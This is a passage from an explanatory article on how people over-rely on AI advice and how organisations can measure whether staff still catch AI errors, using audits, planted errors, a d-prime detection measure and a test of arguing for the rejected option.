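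Asking the same system again is not an independent check, because its second answer comes from the same training and often the same reading of the file. Its first answer also influences the second, since it is still part of the conversation. If the system overlooked the baker's letter, the officer can ask whether sales really fell by 18% and get a correct "yes" that doesn't reveal the omission. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier answer, but the model still has the same tendencies.

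The officer would do better to ask the AI where the file mentions any interruption to the business, and then read those pages. That way the AI only helps with the search, and the evidence comes from the file. Walsh reports that the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI "judge agents" to criticise the output. A separate critic may well find errors, but one built on a similar model could miss the same errors as the first. The baker knows why the shop was closed without relying on any such model.

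### What an organisation could measure

An organisation that adopts any of these designs will need to know whether its staff still catch errors, which it can't determine from the published experiments. Across 18 of the comparisons that Raees and Papangelis classified, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

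The basic figures are how often staff follow correct recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones. To calculate them, the organisation needs cases with known answers. MIT Solve could send its outside judges a random sample of rejected proposals, mixed in with the ones that passed, because otherwise nobody would discover the good proposals it had rejected. Recording people's judgements before they see the advice, as most of the reviewed experiments did, would also help separate those who followed the AI from those who already agreed with it.

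Even the difference between the two rates can mislead. Berger and colleagues treat advice-taking as a detection task, with *H* as the rate at which people accept right advice that contradicts them and *F* as the rate at which they accept wrong advice that does. Their measure of how well people tell the two apart is:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With *H* at 34% and *F* at 20%, the averages from their ten datasets, *d*′ is about 0.43. Suppose a new explanation raises *H* to 50% and *F* to 33%. The difference between the rates grows from 14 to 17 points, but *d*′ is still about 0.43, so people have become more willing to follow the AI without scrutinizing its advice any better. That may still be worth having if the AI is usually right.

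Productive overrides are rare, and they need to be counted separately if there are more than two options. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, an audit of 200 files will contain about 20 errors. If staff corrected half of them, the true correction rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. A small organisation may have to collect results for a year or plant errors to get a useful estimate.

Clicks and reading time are easier to collect but harder to interpret, as the fact-checking experiment showed. They are most useful for finding the extreme cases Caputo mentions, such as approvals made faster than anyone could read the file.

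A more direct test of scrutiny would be to ask the decision-maker to make the best case for the option they rejected. The loan officer would close the AI's text and explain, in a minute or two, why the bank might have approved the loan. A colleague who knew the file would check whether the answer included the strongest evidence. Mentioning the repairs would be better evidence of scrutiny than mentioning only the clean repayment record, which was in the AI's paragraph.

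This measure is inferred from related research, and none of the experiments on AI advice described here has tested it. It fits the finding that people were less impressed by jargon when they had to explain something themselves. It would also reveal when a decision seems inevitable to someone, since a person who sees only one reasonable option should struggle to argue for another. But articulate people might do well without having read the file closely, and anyone allowed to answer in writing could have a language model write the answer. The organisation could test the measure by planting errors in some files and checking whether the people who give the best answers also catch the most errors.
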